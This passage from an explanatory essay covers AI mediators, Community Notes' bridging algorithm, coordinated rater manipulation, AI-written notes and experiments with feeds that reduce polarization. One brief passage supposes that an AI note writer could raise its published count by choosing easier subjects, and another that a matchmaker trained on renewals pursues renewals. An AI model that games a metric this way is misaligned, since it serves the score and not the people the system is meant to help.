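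Confidentiality raises the problem of Ben's job application again, and private messages can also look like taking sides. Human mediators often meet each party alone, but everyone knows about the meetings. Córdova and colleagues' participants rated the shared facilitator above the private one on seven of eight questions, and one disliked that the private one "had different responses for every group member". An assistant could tell the whole group that it is talking to each member separately without revealing what they say, but some people will raise a complaint only if nobody knows they have made one.

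### When one side has more power

Treating both sides alike can favour the stronger one. Suppose a landlord owes a tenant a £1,000 deposit. If talks fail and they go to court, the tenant expects to gain £300, after allowing for the trouble involved, and the landlord expects to lose £500. Both would prefer any settlement between £300 and £500 to a court case. A mediator that splits the difference will propose £400, and both may accept it, although the tenant is owed £1,000.

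Now suppose the mediator tells both of them about a free claims service. With it, the tenant expects to recover £800 and the landlord expects to lose £900, so the midpoint rises to £850. The landlord could object that the mediator has in effect helped the tenant, and that is true, but withholding the information would have helped the landlord by £450. The mediator affects the result either way, so the better question is whether it would give the same information to whichever side needed it.

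Abuse is a harder case because the weaker person may be unable to refuse safely. Suppose Leo checks his partner Maya's phone and wants her to stop seeing her friends. A mediator looking for a compromise might suggest that she see them once a month. That would reward Leo for an unreasonable demand and take away a freedom Maya should never have had to negotiate.

If she is afraid of him, she may also agree at once. Her agreement would raise *ProMediate*'s consensus score, and a model trained with Anantaprayoon and colleagues' method would receive a higher reward for it than for a refusal, which scores zero. A mediator therefore needs to be able to end a negotiation without an agreement, and its training shouldn't always count this as failure. *ProMediate* also warns that an AI's reply to abusive language could make matters worse.

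Human mediators often screen for abuse by speaking to each person alone, and may decline the case. An AI assistant can't safely do the same if Leo reads Maya's messages. If it suddenly refuses to mediate, he may guess that she has told it something. As with Ben's secret, a fixed rule avoids giving this away. The assistant can say from the start that it never negotiates demands to read someone's phone or limits on whom they may see.

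Maya may also ask for advice on her own, and the research on sycophancy could mislead a developer about how the assistant should respond. Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately used fairly low-stakes conflicts, in which more willingness to apologise is usually a good sign. An assistant that encouraged an apology in every conflict could send Maya back to someone dangerous. The assistant can't verify her account, and Leo might tell it that he is the victim. But it can help either of them find somewhere safe to stay without first deciding who is telling the truth.

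## Ranking by agreement across divides

In a forum with 50,000 members, a mediator can't talk to every pair of opponents as it can to Dana and Omar, so it affects how people get on mainly by choosing which posts they see. Most social media feeds rank posts by engagement, meaning the clicks, comments and shares each post is predicted to attract. A post that insults half its readers can rank high because both the people who enjoy it and the people it infuriates reply. Ranking by majority vote doesn't promote infuriating posts in the same way, but it lets the larger side decide what everyone sees.

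Bridging means rewarding content or conduct that people on both sides of a divide approve of. It aims to increase understanding and trust between the sides, so that they can argue productively or work together even if they never agree. Approval from both sides is only a proxy for that aim, because both sides can like a picture of a kitten that doesn't help anyone understand an opponent.

The largest bridging system is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) began testing in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. At first, a note qualified if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm that replaced this rule and selects notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

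### How Community Notes scores a note

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the general level of ratings across the site.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who finds most notes helpful.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.
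- *i*ₙ, the note's intercept, is the helpfulness that remains after the model has allowed for leniency and viewpoint.

The software receives no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty on large values. As a result, raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar positions. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept, but only 0.03 times the square of each position.

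Suppose 80% of raters are on one side, at *f*ᵤ = +1, and 20% are on the other, at −1. All are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), μ is 0.2, and there are no penalties. Ninety percent of the larger side and 10% of the smaller side find note A helpful, while 70% of each side find note B helpful.

| Note | Larger side | Smaller side | Average rating | Position *f*ₙ | Intercept *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
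| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |

For note A, the model needs 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.9 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.1, which gives an intercept of 0.30. A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear in public, so X would show only note B, even though note A has the higher average.

In this example, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' approval, minus μ. The sizes of the two sides don't affect it, so the 20% count for as much as the 80%. But strong support on one side can still make up for weak support on the other. If everyone on the larger side and a fifth of the smaller side liked a note, its intercept would be exactly 0.40 and it would pass. It would score only 0.20 on the stricter measure from the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues, which is the lowest support in any group.

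The unequal penalties matter when only one side has rated a note. If only the larger side had rated note A, the ratings would determine that *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ add up to about 0.7, but not how to divide the total. The penalty is smallest when the intercept is 0.12 and the position is 0.58, so the model attributes most of the one-sided support to viewpoint. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a large and unanimous coalition can't give a note a high intercept if the note appeals to nobody else.

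Notes at −0.08 or below get the label "not helpful", and those between the two cut-offs "need more ratings". Wojcik and colleagues set a demanding standard because they considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one. Their algorithm scores the notes, drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then scores the notes again. X has since added further checks, including a rule that a note's position can be no more than 0.5 from zero.

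In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans found the new selection more helpful by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the measured effect of the one chosen. In a later survey with new notes, the reduction was 26%, although that survey also included notes that scored too low for public display.

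### More than one divide

A model that places everyone on a single line can represent only one kind of disagreement. Suppose two left-wing raters disagree about whether to trust public health agencies, but both find a note about vaccines helpful. If they have similar positions on the line, the model treats them as people who usually agree, even though the note has bridged a real disagreement.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on two axes. The first axis resembled the left-right divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions, because notes about Covid and Ukraine lay furthest out on it. To test whether the second axis was real, they held out some ratings in a later, smaller release of the data and tried to predict them. Adding the second axis reduced the prediction error by 6%,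 while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%.

They also estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used those positions to predict ratings of notes about Covid and Ukraine. The second axis improved these predictions too, so it reflects a difference between raters, not just between subjects. This test doesn't establish that the difference is trust in institutions.

The second divide is closely related to which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split left from right. X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it.

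Adding a second axis to the present rule would show who supports the outlying notes, but it wouldn't get them published, because their intercepts stay low in the two-axis model. X could then require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than today's rule, or accept agreement across either, which would be looser. The stricter rule would also need ratings from more kinds of people, and many notes already have too few ratings.

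### Notes that run out of ratings

The penalty on the intercept has a side effect. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works like about nine imaginary ratings that pull every new note toward zero. If *k* people have rated a note, and their ratings are on average *r* higher than the model would expect from their leniency and viewpoints, then

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

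For note B, *r* is 0.5. With 20 ratings, its intercept is only 0.35, and it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, even if both sides like it equally from the start.

Laprevotte plotted 529,847 unpublished notes that passed the core algorithm's other checks. Of these, 178,783 (33.7%) had a high enough average but too few ratings. Waiting seldom solves the problem, since 68.8% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established raters after the first three days. Publishing the whole group would be a mistake, because some of the notes were probably just lucky in their first few ratings.

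The requirement is hardest to meet in small language communities. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 7.8% of the notes written in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The median number of ratings was 19 for Greek notes and 37 for all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek rate to 11.7%, so the shortage of raters accounts for most of the gap.

Laprevotte's remedy is to publish by precedent. The software describes each note by eight measurements: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters, each counted separately for the two sides. It publishes a note if four conditions hold:

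1. The evidence for the note is at least as strong, on all eight measurements, as the evidence was for five notes that X has already published.
2. No note that X rated "not helpful" had evidence at least as strong on all eight.
3. The total support is worth about eight typical ratings or more.
4. The note would still qualify if one more person on either side rated it as harshly as possible.

In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule selected 75.4% of the notes that X had published and added 35,945 others. When both systems published a note, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. Laprevotte judged quality by the ratings of people to whom X had shown notes at random. These people rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for X's published notes overall. About a third of the notes that the rule added early no longer qualified once all their ratings were in,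 which suggests that luck played a part. Rechecking the notes before their status became final would leave 22,351 added notes, which were as good as X's own.

The rule also makes some manipulation easier. If X added it to the present system, five accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%. But one established account could block only 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether a missing correction or a false one does more harm.

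### Raters who want to change the result

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Because they had created the notes, they knew which ones were helpful. They then made some raters mark down every helpful note from one side.

When these saboteurs made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or chose notes by viewpoint, 5% could be enough to block nine in ten of the targeted notes. The filter for unreliable raters fails because it compares raters with the provisional results. Once there are enough saboteurs to change those results, the filter counts them as reliable.

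The algorithm made many mistakes even when everyone was honest. In the most favourable of the large simulations, between 30% and 40% of helpful notes stayed hidden, and a similar share of published notes fell below the standard, though most not by much. The exact rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people rate. About a million people have rated notes on X, so 5% of them would be more than 50,000 accounts.

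A much smaller group could matter if its members rated far more often than everyone else. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, found that a fifth of raters had given about 80% of the 184 million ratings. The most active raters were also the most polarised, judging by how they rated notes on posts by Republicans and Democrats. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 public notes, or 3%, lost their public status.

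Removing ten very active raters also removes a great many ratings, and a note just above the threshold for publication can fall below it simply because it has fewer ratings. The result therefore doesn't show that ten partisans decide what X publishes. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the effect comes from who the ten are. Either way, whether thousands of notes are published depends on whether a few volunteers keep rating.

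Saboteurs can also try to get notes approved. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes above the core algorithm's approval threshold. X has since introduced countermeasures.

### When AI writes the notes

X now lets developers run AI accounts that write notes, though people still rate the notes. Two studies of these accounts appear to disagree. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026.

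| Study | AI notes that X showed | Human notes that X showed | Which human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | Those on the same posts |
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | All |

The human rate in the first study is twice that in the second. AI accounts may write only about posts that enough users have flagged as misleading, and flagged posts probably attract more raters. The R Street Institute compared AI notes on such posts with human notes on posts of every kind, so some of the AI advantage probably comes from which posts the notes were on. Li and Bakker's comparison instead puts the AI notes at a disadvantage. Their AI writer had to wait for the flags, so its notes usually came later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

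Individual raters in the political centre scored Li and Bakker's AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same for left-leaning raters at −0.5 on the viewpoint line, but the study's estimates imply an advantage of only about 0.01 for right-leaning raters at +0.5. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher intercepts (0.21 versus 0.18), but the difference in how many would have qualified for publication was not statistically significant.

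Li and Bakker designed their AI note writer to appeal across the divide. They told it to look for sources from the whole political spectrum and used one of X's tools to screen out opinionated wording. Raters more often said that the AI notes had good sources and less often said that they were argumentative. Designers of a bridging score would hope for this result, since the easiest way to please both sides was to write a better note.

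But a neutrally worded note still isn't useful if the post didn't need one. In the R Street Institute's data, raters who marked an AI note "not helpful" said 50.6% of the time that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained the origin of a character in a meme, but the post was a joke. The institute estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes as unnecessary. Even so, AI notes received about 304 ratings for each one that X showed, compared with 908 for human notes.

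A writer can also get more of its notes published by choosing easier subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud but only 6.7% of those about immigration. An operator who wanted to maximize published notes would have little reason to work on immigration, even though corrections are scarcer there. AI accounts are still writing about politics, however. The R Street Institute found that X showed 15.8% of their political notes, compared with 5.7% of those written by humans.

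Bridging also can't detect a mistake that both sides share. With thousands of independent writers, such mistakes would at least vary. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report that eight AI accounts were writing half of all notes. If several of those accounts relied on the same model or the same few news sites, one error could appear, inoffensively worded, under many posts.

### Claims that divide people

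Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher, proposed in a working paper that whole social media feeds should use bridging. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, replied that a system would soften debate and silence some views if it pursued bridging too hard. Clyde asks whether climate campaigners should tone down alarming news to suit the ranking. Some extreme positions turn out to be right, and a minority's complaint about how others treat it will often divide people because those others would have to change.

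The publication rates for scams and immigration fit this objection but don't prove it, because notes on divisive subjects may be worse. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes were on the same side of the political axis as their authors, and a partisan note about immigration may deserve its low score. The AI accounts' results also suggest that careful notes on politics can pass, though those accounts may have picked easier political posts.

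Defenders of bridging reply that they want to change how people disagree, not remove disagreement, so that the sides can still deal with each other. They point out that the alternatives also silence people. A feed that ranks by engagement favours whoever provokes the most replies, which can bury a careful argument from a minority as easily as one from a majority.

The arithmetic of the two notes supports part of this reply. Suppose 95% of the smaller side and 15% of the larger side accept a claim. Its average rating is 0.31, so it would lose a majority vote badly. But its intercept is 0.35, just short of the bar, and it would pass if another tenth of the larger side accepted it. The smaller side is also protected from the larger one, since a note that everyone on the larger side likes and everyone on the smaller side rejects gets an intercept of only 0.30.

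This protects a minority only if it forms one side of the divide the model has found. Wheelchair users, for example, are probably spread across both political camps. If 3% of each camp use wheelchairs and only they see why a note about a station's broken lift matters, the note will fail on both sides. Bridging can even work against such a group. If 70% of both camps like a note that mocks wheelchair users, it scores 0.50, the same as note B. Similarly, if the book club splits into two cliques that agree only that Omar is tiresome, a joke at his expense will bridge them. Defenders of bridging accept that a system may need separate rules against content that unites people in a shared prejudice.

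How much the objection matters also depends on what happens to low-scoring content. When X withholds a note, its author can still make the point in an ordinary post. In a feed that ranked everything by bridging, that post might reach almost nobody. An operator could reduce the harm by ranking on other factors too, or by reserving some places in the feed for posts that a minority values highly and most others dislike.

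## What bridging feeds do to people

Defenders of bridging scores care mainly about how sorting posts this way affects readers. They expect people who see more of what both sides approve of to become less hostile toward the other side. Testing this requires changing what real users see and then asking them how they feel about the other side.

### Measuring hostility

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). If Ana gives her own party 72 and the other party 32, her gap is 40 degrees. The gap narrows by 5 degrees if she rates the other party 5 degrees higher or her own party 5 degrees lower. Some studies report only the rating of the other party, so results from two studies may not measure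 the same thing even if both are in degrees.

An average also doesn't show who changed. A fall of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone shifted a little, or that one person in twenty shifted by 30 degrees and nobody else did.

### Five feeds in one experiment

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking methods on 9,386 people in the United States for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Three of the methods won a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned a changed version. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged.

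- Uprank Bridging reorders posts and comments to favour those that software rates high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic does the same but also pushes down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the posts with ones that break political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
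- Diverse Approval replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 credible news outlets with varied politics, matched to topics in the user's feed.

The table shows the effects in standard deviations, except for time on X, which is in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

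| Method | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The polarization measure combines the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each party. A fall of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person was less polarized than about 51% of the control group, compared with 50% if the feeds had no effect.

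The thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues note that the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the drop equals two and a half years of growth. But the thermometer result alone is significant only at the 10% level. People seem to have warmed to the other party and cooled toward their own by similar amounts, though neither change is significant by itself. About half of the improvement may therefore be people liking their own party less.

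People's general trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how far the other party supports violence. Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. The empathy result is disappointing because bridging aims at understanding as well as warmth, and one of the empathy questions was about how hard people found it to see things from the other party's point of view.

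The trial's registration, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), names polarization as one of several main outcomes, and Stray and colleagues count ten. With ten outcomes, one can easily look significant by luck. Under a strict correction for that number, the fall in polarization would no longer be significant, but the finding of worse experiences still would be. All five methods showed a fall in polarization, but they share one control group. If that group became more hostile for some other reason, all five methods would appear to reduce polarization.

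### Time and enjoyment

Time on Facebook fell by about 7% (0.37 minutes a day) and on Reddit by about 11% (0.2 minutes), while time on X rose by about 11% (0.32 minutes). The changes in minutes are small because the experiment covered only desktop browsing, which averaged about eight and a half minutes a day across the three sites. A company could well object to losing 7% of the time people spend on its site.

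The pooled time figures also seem to reflect only the two reordering methods, whose results they match almost exactly. A plain average of all five methods would put the increase on X at about 0.13 minutes. This is probably because the analysis compared people with the same start date, and most control users started at the same time as the reordering groups, a month before the other groups. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute, so whether bridging reduces engagement depends on the method as well as the site.

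To measure experiences, the researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Treated users' combined score was 0.038 standard deviations worse, mostly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other side may simply be "kind of a downer". It also says that the team didn't really test the feeds on users beforehand.

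### The method closest to cross-party approval

Diverse Approval, the method that follows the principle behind Community Notes most closely, had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.046 standard deviations to a rise of 0.024. That range includes effects as large as those of the two best methods, so the result doesn't show that the principle fails. The researchers don't have enough data to tell the five methods apart.

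The experiment also tested a weak version of the idea, because a language model approved the posts instead of actual Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4o mini guessed, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average member of each party would find a post, and a post qualified if both guesses were at least 3. The researchers didn't systematically check the guesses. The method reached Facebook only two weeks before the election, and until then a bug stopped it from working for people who used X through its old twitter.com address.

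Only two methods had a significant effect on their own, one that pushed down hostile posts and one that added news chosen for its reliability. Promoting constructive posts without pushing down hostile ones had no significant effect. This may mean people react more to seeing less contempt than to seeing more agreement, but the difference between the two reordering methods could also be due to chance.

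### Ten days on X

An earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025), dealt only with hostile posts. The researchers studied 1,256 American users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024, leaving their feeds alone for three days and changing them for seven. A language model checked political posts for eight warning signs, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile.

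Pushing hostile posts far down the feed made people rate the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. In a parallel experiment, adding hostile posts made people 2.48 degrees colder. The opposite results make it more likely that the posts themselves were responsible. People with fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but the survey afterwards found no lasting difference in emotions. The researchers measured warmth only up to the day after the experiment, so we don't know whether the change lasted beyond that.

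The 2.11 degrees can't be compared directly with the Ranking Challenge's 1.5, because Piccardi and colleagues report only warmth toward the other party, not the gap.

The participants differed too. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds had a reasonable amount of politics, and these people then averaged 44 minutes a day on X. About a tenth of the posts they saw were hostile, and the treatment removed 91% of that exposure. Many people in the Ranking Challenge hardly used X on their computers. Among those who hadn't used it on a computer at all before the changes began, polarization fell by 0.015 standard deviations, which isn't significant.

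The effect of cleaner feeds on engagement is less clear. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the published version found that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found nothing

In 2023, researchers working with Meta published results from large experiments run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The experiments replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, reduced reshared posts, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on polarization and other political attitudes as robustly null.

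Those experiments changed where posts came from or how they were ordered, without checking what the posts said. A chronological feed shows every new post, including insults. Seeing more posts from the other side may not help if they are the angriest ones. The Ranking Challenge's organisers consider this the most likely explanation for the different results.

People's earlier use of the platforms may also have mattered. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment included 4,965 users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow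 conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss the algorithm's earlier effects.

This doesn't fully explain the null results on hostility, because Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. The studies also cover different platforms and years. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, warn that findings about Facebook may not hold for TikTok, and that findings about Twitter four years ago may not hold for X.

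### One changed feed in an unchanged network

The extension changes what participants see but hardly affects anyone else. Suppose a columnist has 10,000 readers on X, and insulting the other party doubles the replies. If the experiment hides the insults from five of those readers, the columnist loses 0.05% of the audience and has no reason to write differently. If X hid them from everyone, the columnist would have to drop the insults to keep the audience.

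*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about the opposing party attract particularly many comments and reactions, especially angry ones. This gives people who post an incentive to write about the other party, and an experiment on scattered users leaves that incentive in place. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues' guide *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that browser extensions can't be used for experiments that must change whole groups together. Experiments with extensions show how individuals respond while everyone around them behaves as before.

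Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, for three reasons. It would reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who became less hostile would share less hostile material, so their friends would see less of it. And journalists, politicians and other authors would adapt to what the ranking rewards.

The first reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on how people adapt. There is some evidence against the second. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky. An engagement-based feed showed people much more moral outrage than a chronological feed did, and made their networks seem more hostile to the other party. But it didn't significantly change what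 they posted, liked or shared. If less hostile feeds also leave people's sharing unchanged, they won't help those people's friends much, at least within two months.

Authors might also learn to write whatever the software scores highly, rather than what the score was meant to encourage. The Ranking Challenge's organisers planned to reward "nuance", but they dropped that score because it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had kept it, authors would have learned to write longer comments, which could still be contemptuous. Hostile users could also move to a platform that still rewards them, which would make the first platform calmer without making anyone less hostile.

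A platform could learn more by randomising whole communities, as CoupLink did with regions. The communities would need few links between them, and the experiment would have to run long enough for authors to notice what had changed.

### Slightly less hostile and slightly less pleased

On average, users in the Ranking Challenge became a little less hostile and reported slightly worse experiences. Because the two effects are on different scales, we can't subtract one from the other. Anyone who argues for accepting this trade-off has to show that the fall in hostility is worth something.

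It is hard to ask people to put up with a worse feed if all that changes is their score on a feeling thermometer. Stray and colleagues cite research that links affective polarization to distrust, political violence and weaker support for democracy, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence for some of these links. In their own experiment, trust rose but support for violence didn't fall.

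The benefit would also have to last. One-off measures, such as a conversation with an opponent, narrow the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect tends to fade. A changed feed can run indefinitely, and the fall in polarization appeared after months of use. The experiment doesn't show whether people would stay less hostile if the feed changed back.

Much of the benefit may go to people other than the user. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and a bridging feed lowers each member's enjoyment by 1 point. Each member who becomes less hostile makes the forum 0.002 points better for every other member. If everyone uses the feed, each person gains about 2 points and loses 1. But anyone who switches back recovers the lost point and still benefits from everyone else's restraint, so every member could reasonably support the feed as a common rule while wanting to be exempt from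 it. If the benefit were only 0.0005 points, each person would gain about half a point and lose 1, and the rule would be a mistake. The Ranking Challenge results can't show which case is closer to the truth, because the study surveyed treated users about their own feeds and left everyone else's feeds unchanged.

The downsides would also need to be shared fairly. Polarization fell by similar amounts among Democrats and other participants, but experiences worsened by about 0.050 standard deviations among Democrats and only 0.015 among the rest. When a feed hides angry posts, people who rely on it for news of how officials treat their community may also lose more than casual readers do. This is another form of the minority objection.

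It also isn't clear that reducing polarization requires making users' experience worse. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization without a significant loss in reported experience, although the data don't rule out a loss as large as the average one. The Bluesky experiment is more encouraging. One of its feeds reduced the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less prominent and favoured constructive ones. After the election, users of that feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. However, the researchers had built both feeds, so the experiment didn't compare the better one with a feed that a company had refined for years.

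Participants might refuse even a good trade. The recruitment survey asked them to accept "small changes to which content you see" from researchers who hoped to improve the user experience. They didn't know which changes they would get, and telling them could have biased their answers. So in consenting to the experiment, they didn't endorse a feed designed to alter how they feel about political opponents. Some people believe their opponents deserve hostility, and would object to such a feed even if they enjoyed the result.

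Asking people which posts they like wouldn't settle the matter, because people can reject an angry feed without wanting one that brings them closer to their opponents. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified posts hostile to the other political side, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but may have shown them more posts from their own side.

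In a better test, researchers would tell participants afterwards what the feed had done, including the worse experiences, and let them choose whether to keep it. They would also ask separately whether participants wanted it for everyone, since the answers can differ, as the forum example shows. Some of the Ranking Challenge's team are now building feeds that Bluesky users can choose. People who pick such a feed are probably already less hostile than average, so its popularity wouldn't show that other users would accept it as the default.

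## Who sets the mediator's goal

Each member of a forum can pick their own feed, but somebody has to choose the default and set the goal for a shared assistant or a matchmaker. Today the operator usually does this. Members could do it instead, or competition between providers might push every system toward what its users want.

### The operator decides

Operators set a goal whenever they choose what to measure. If a dating company trains its matchmaking system on subscription renewals, renewals become the goal, even if nobody at the company wrote that down. Law, reputation and the risk of losing users each limit this power, but not by much.

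The law mostly restricts what a mediator may do, rather than setting its goal. After the Dutch decision on Breeze, the app had to prevent racial discrimination, but its owners could still choose whether to maximise matches, messages or revenue. To enforce even that limit, a user has to find out what the system does. LaCroix takes a list from economics of the ways people who delegate a task can lack information, and all of them apply to a matchmaker. Users can't judge its quality before they join and can't see whom it passed over. If they notice something wrong, they may be unable to prove it to a court.

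Reputation depends on the same information. Users can warn each other that an app's matches never reply, but they will hardly notice if the app slowly narrows the range of people they meet.

Leaving is difficult because a user's friends or possible matches stay behind. Suppose Chloe has ten friends on a forum, and each friend's presence is worth 1 point to her. A rival forum has rules that she likes better by 3 points. If she moves alone, she gains 3 points and loses 10. She gains by moving only after four friends have gone, when she would have 7 points at the rival (4 for friends and 3 for the rules) and 6 if she stayed. If all eleven are friends with each other, everyone would gain by moving together, but each has a reason to wait. The operator can impose rules worth up to 10 points less than the rival's before anyone gains by leaving alone.

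Leaving isn't a remedy for Omar, because if he quits the book club over its assistant's bad treatment of him, Dana gets what she asked for.

An operator can weaken this hold by letting people switch mediators without leaving the network, as Bluesky does by letting users choose their feeds. Chloe could then keep her friends and get the ranking she prefers, though this approach does not work for a shared guest list.

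### The community decides

*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where communities pay for the ranking of posts and steer it. Each person belongs to several overlapping communities, such as a city, a profession and a religion. In each community, software looks for posts that members accept across their internal divides. It also finds posts that divide members and pairs them with posts from the other side. Labels show readers whether a community, such as their city, agrees on a post or is debating it, so that they know what other members are seeing.

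The attention that person *p* gives to post *m* is proportional to

λ(*p*) ψ(*m*, *p*) + Σ *d*(*c*, *p*) λ(*c*) ψ(*m*, *c*)

where the sum runs over the communities *c* to which the person belongs.

- ψ(*m*, *c*) is the post's score in the community. It multiplies members' interest in the post by how well it bridges their divides or how clearly it represents one side, whichever is greater.
- *d*(*c*, *p*) is the person's devotion to the community, which they can adjust.
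- λ(*c*) is the weight the ranking gives to the community. A community raises it by paying more or by accepting advertisements.
- The first term does the same for the person, treating their communities as the sides that a post might reconcile.

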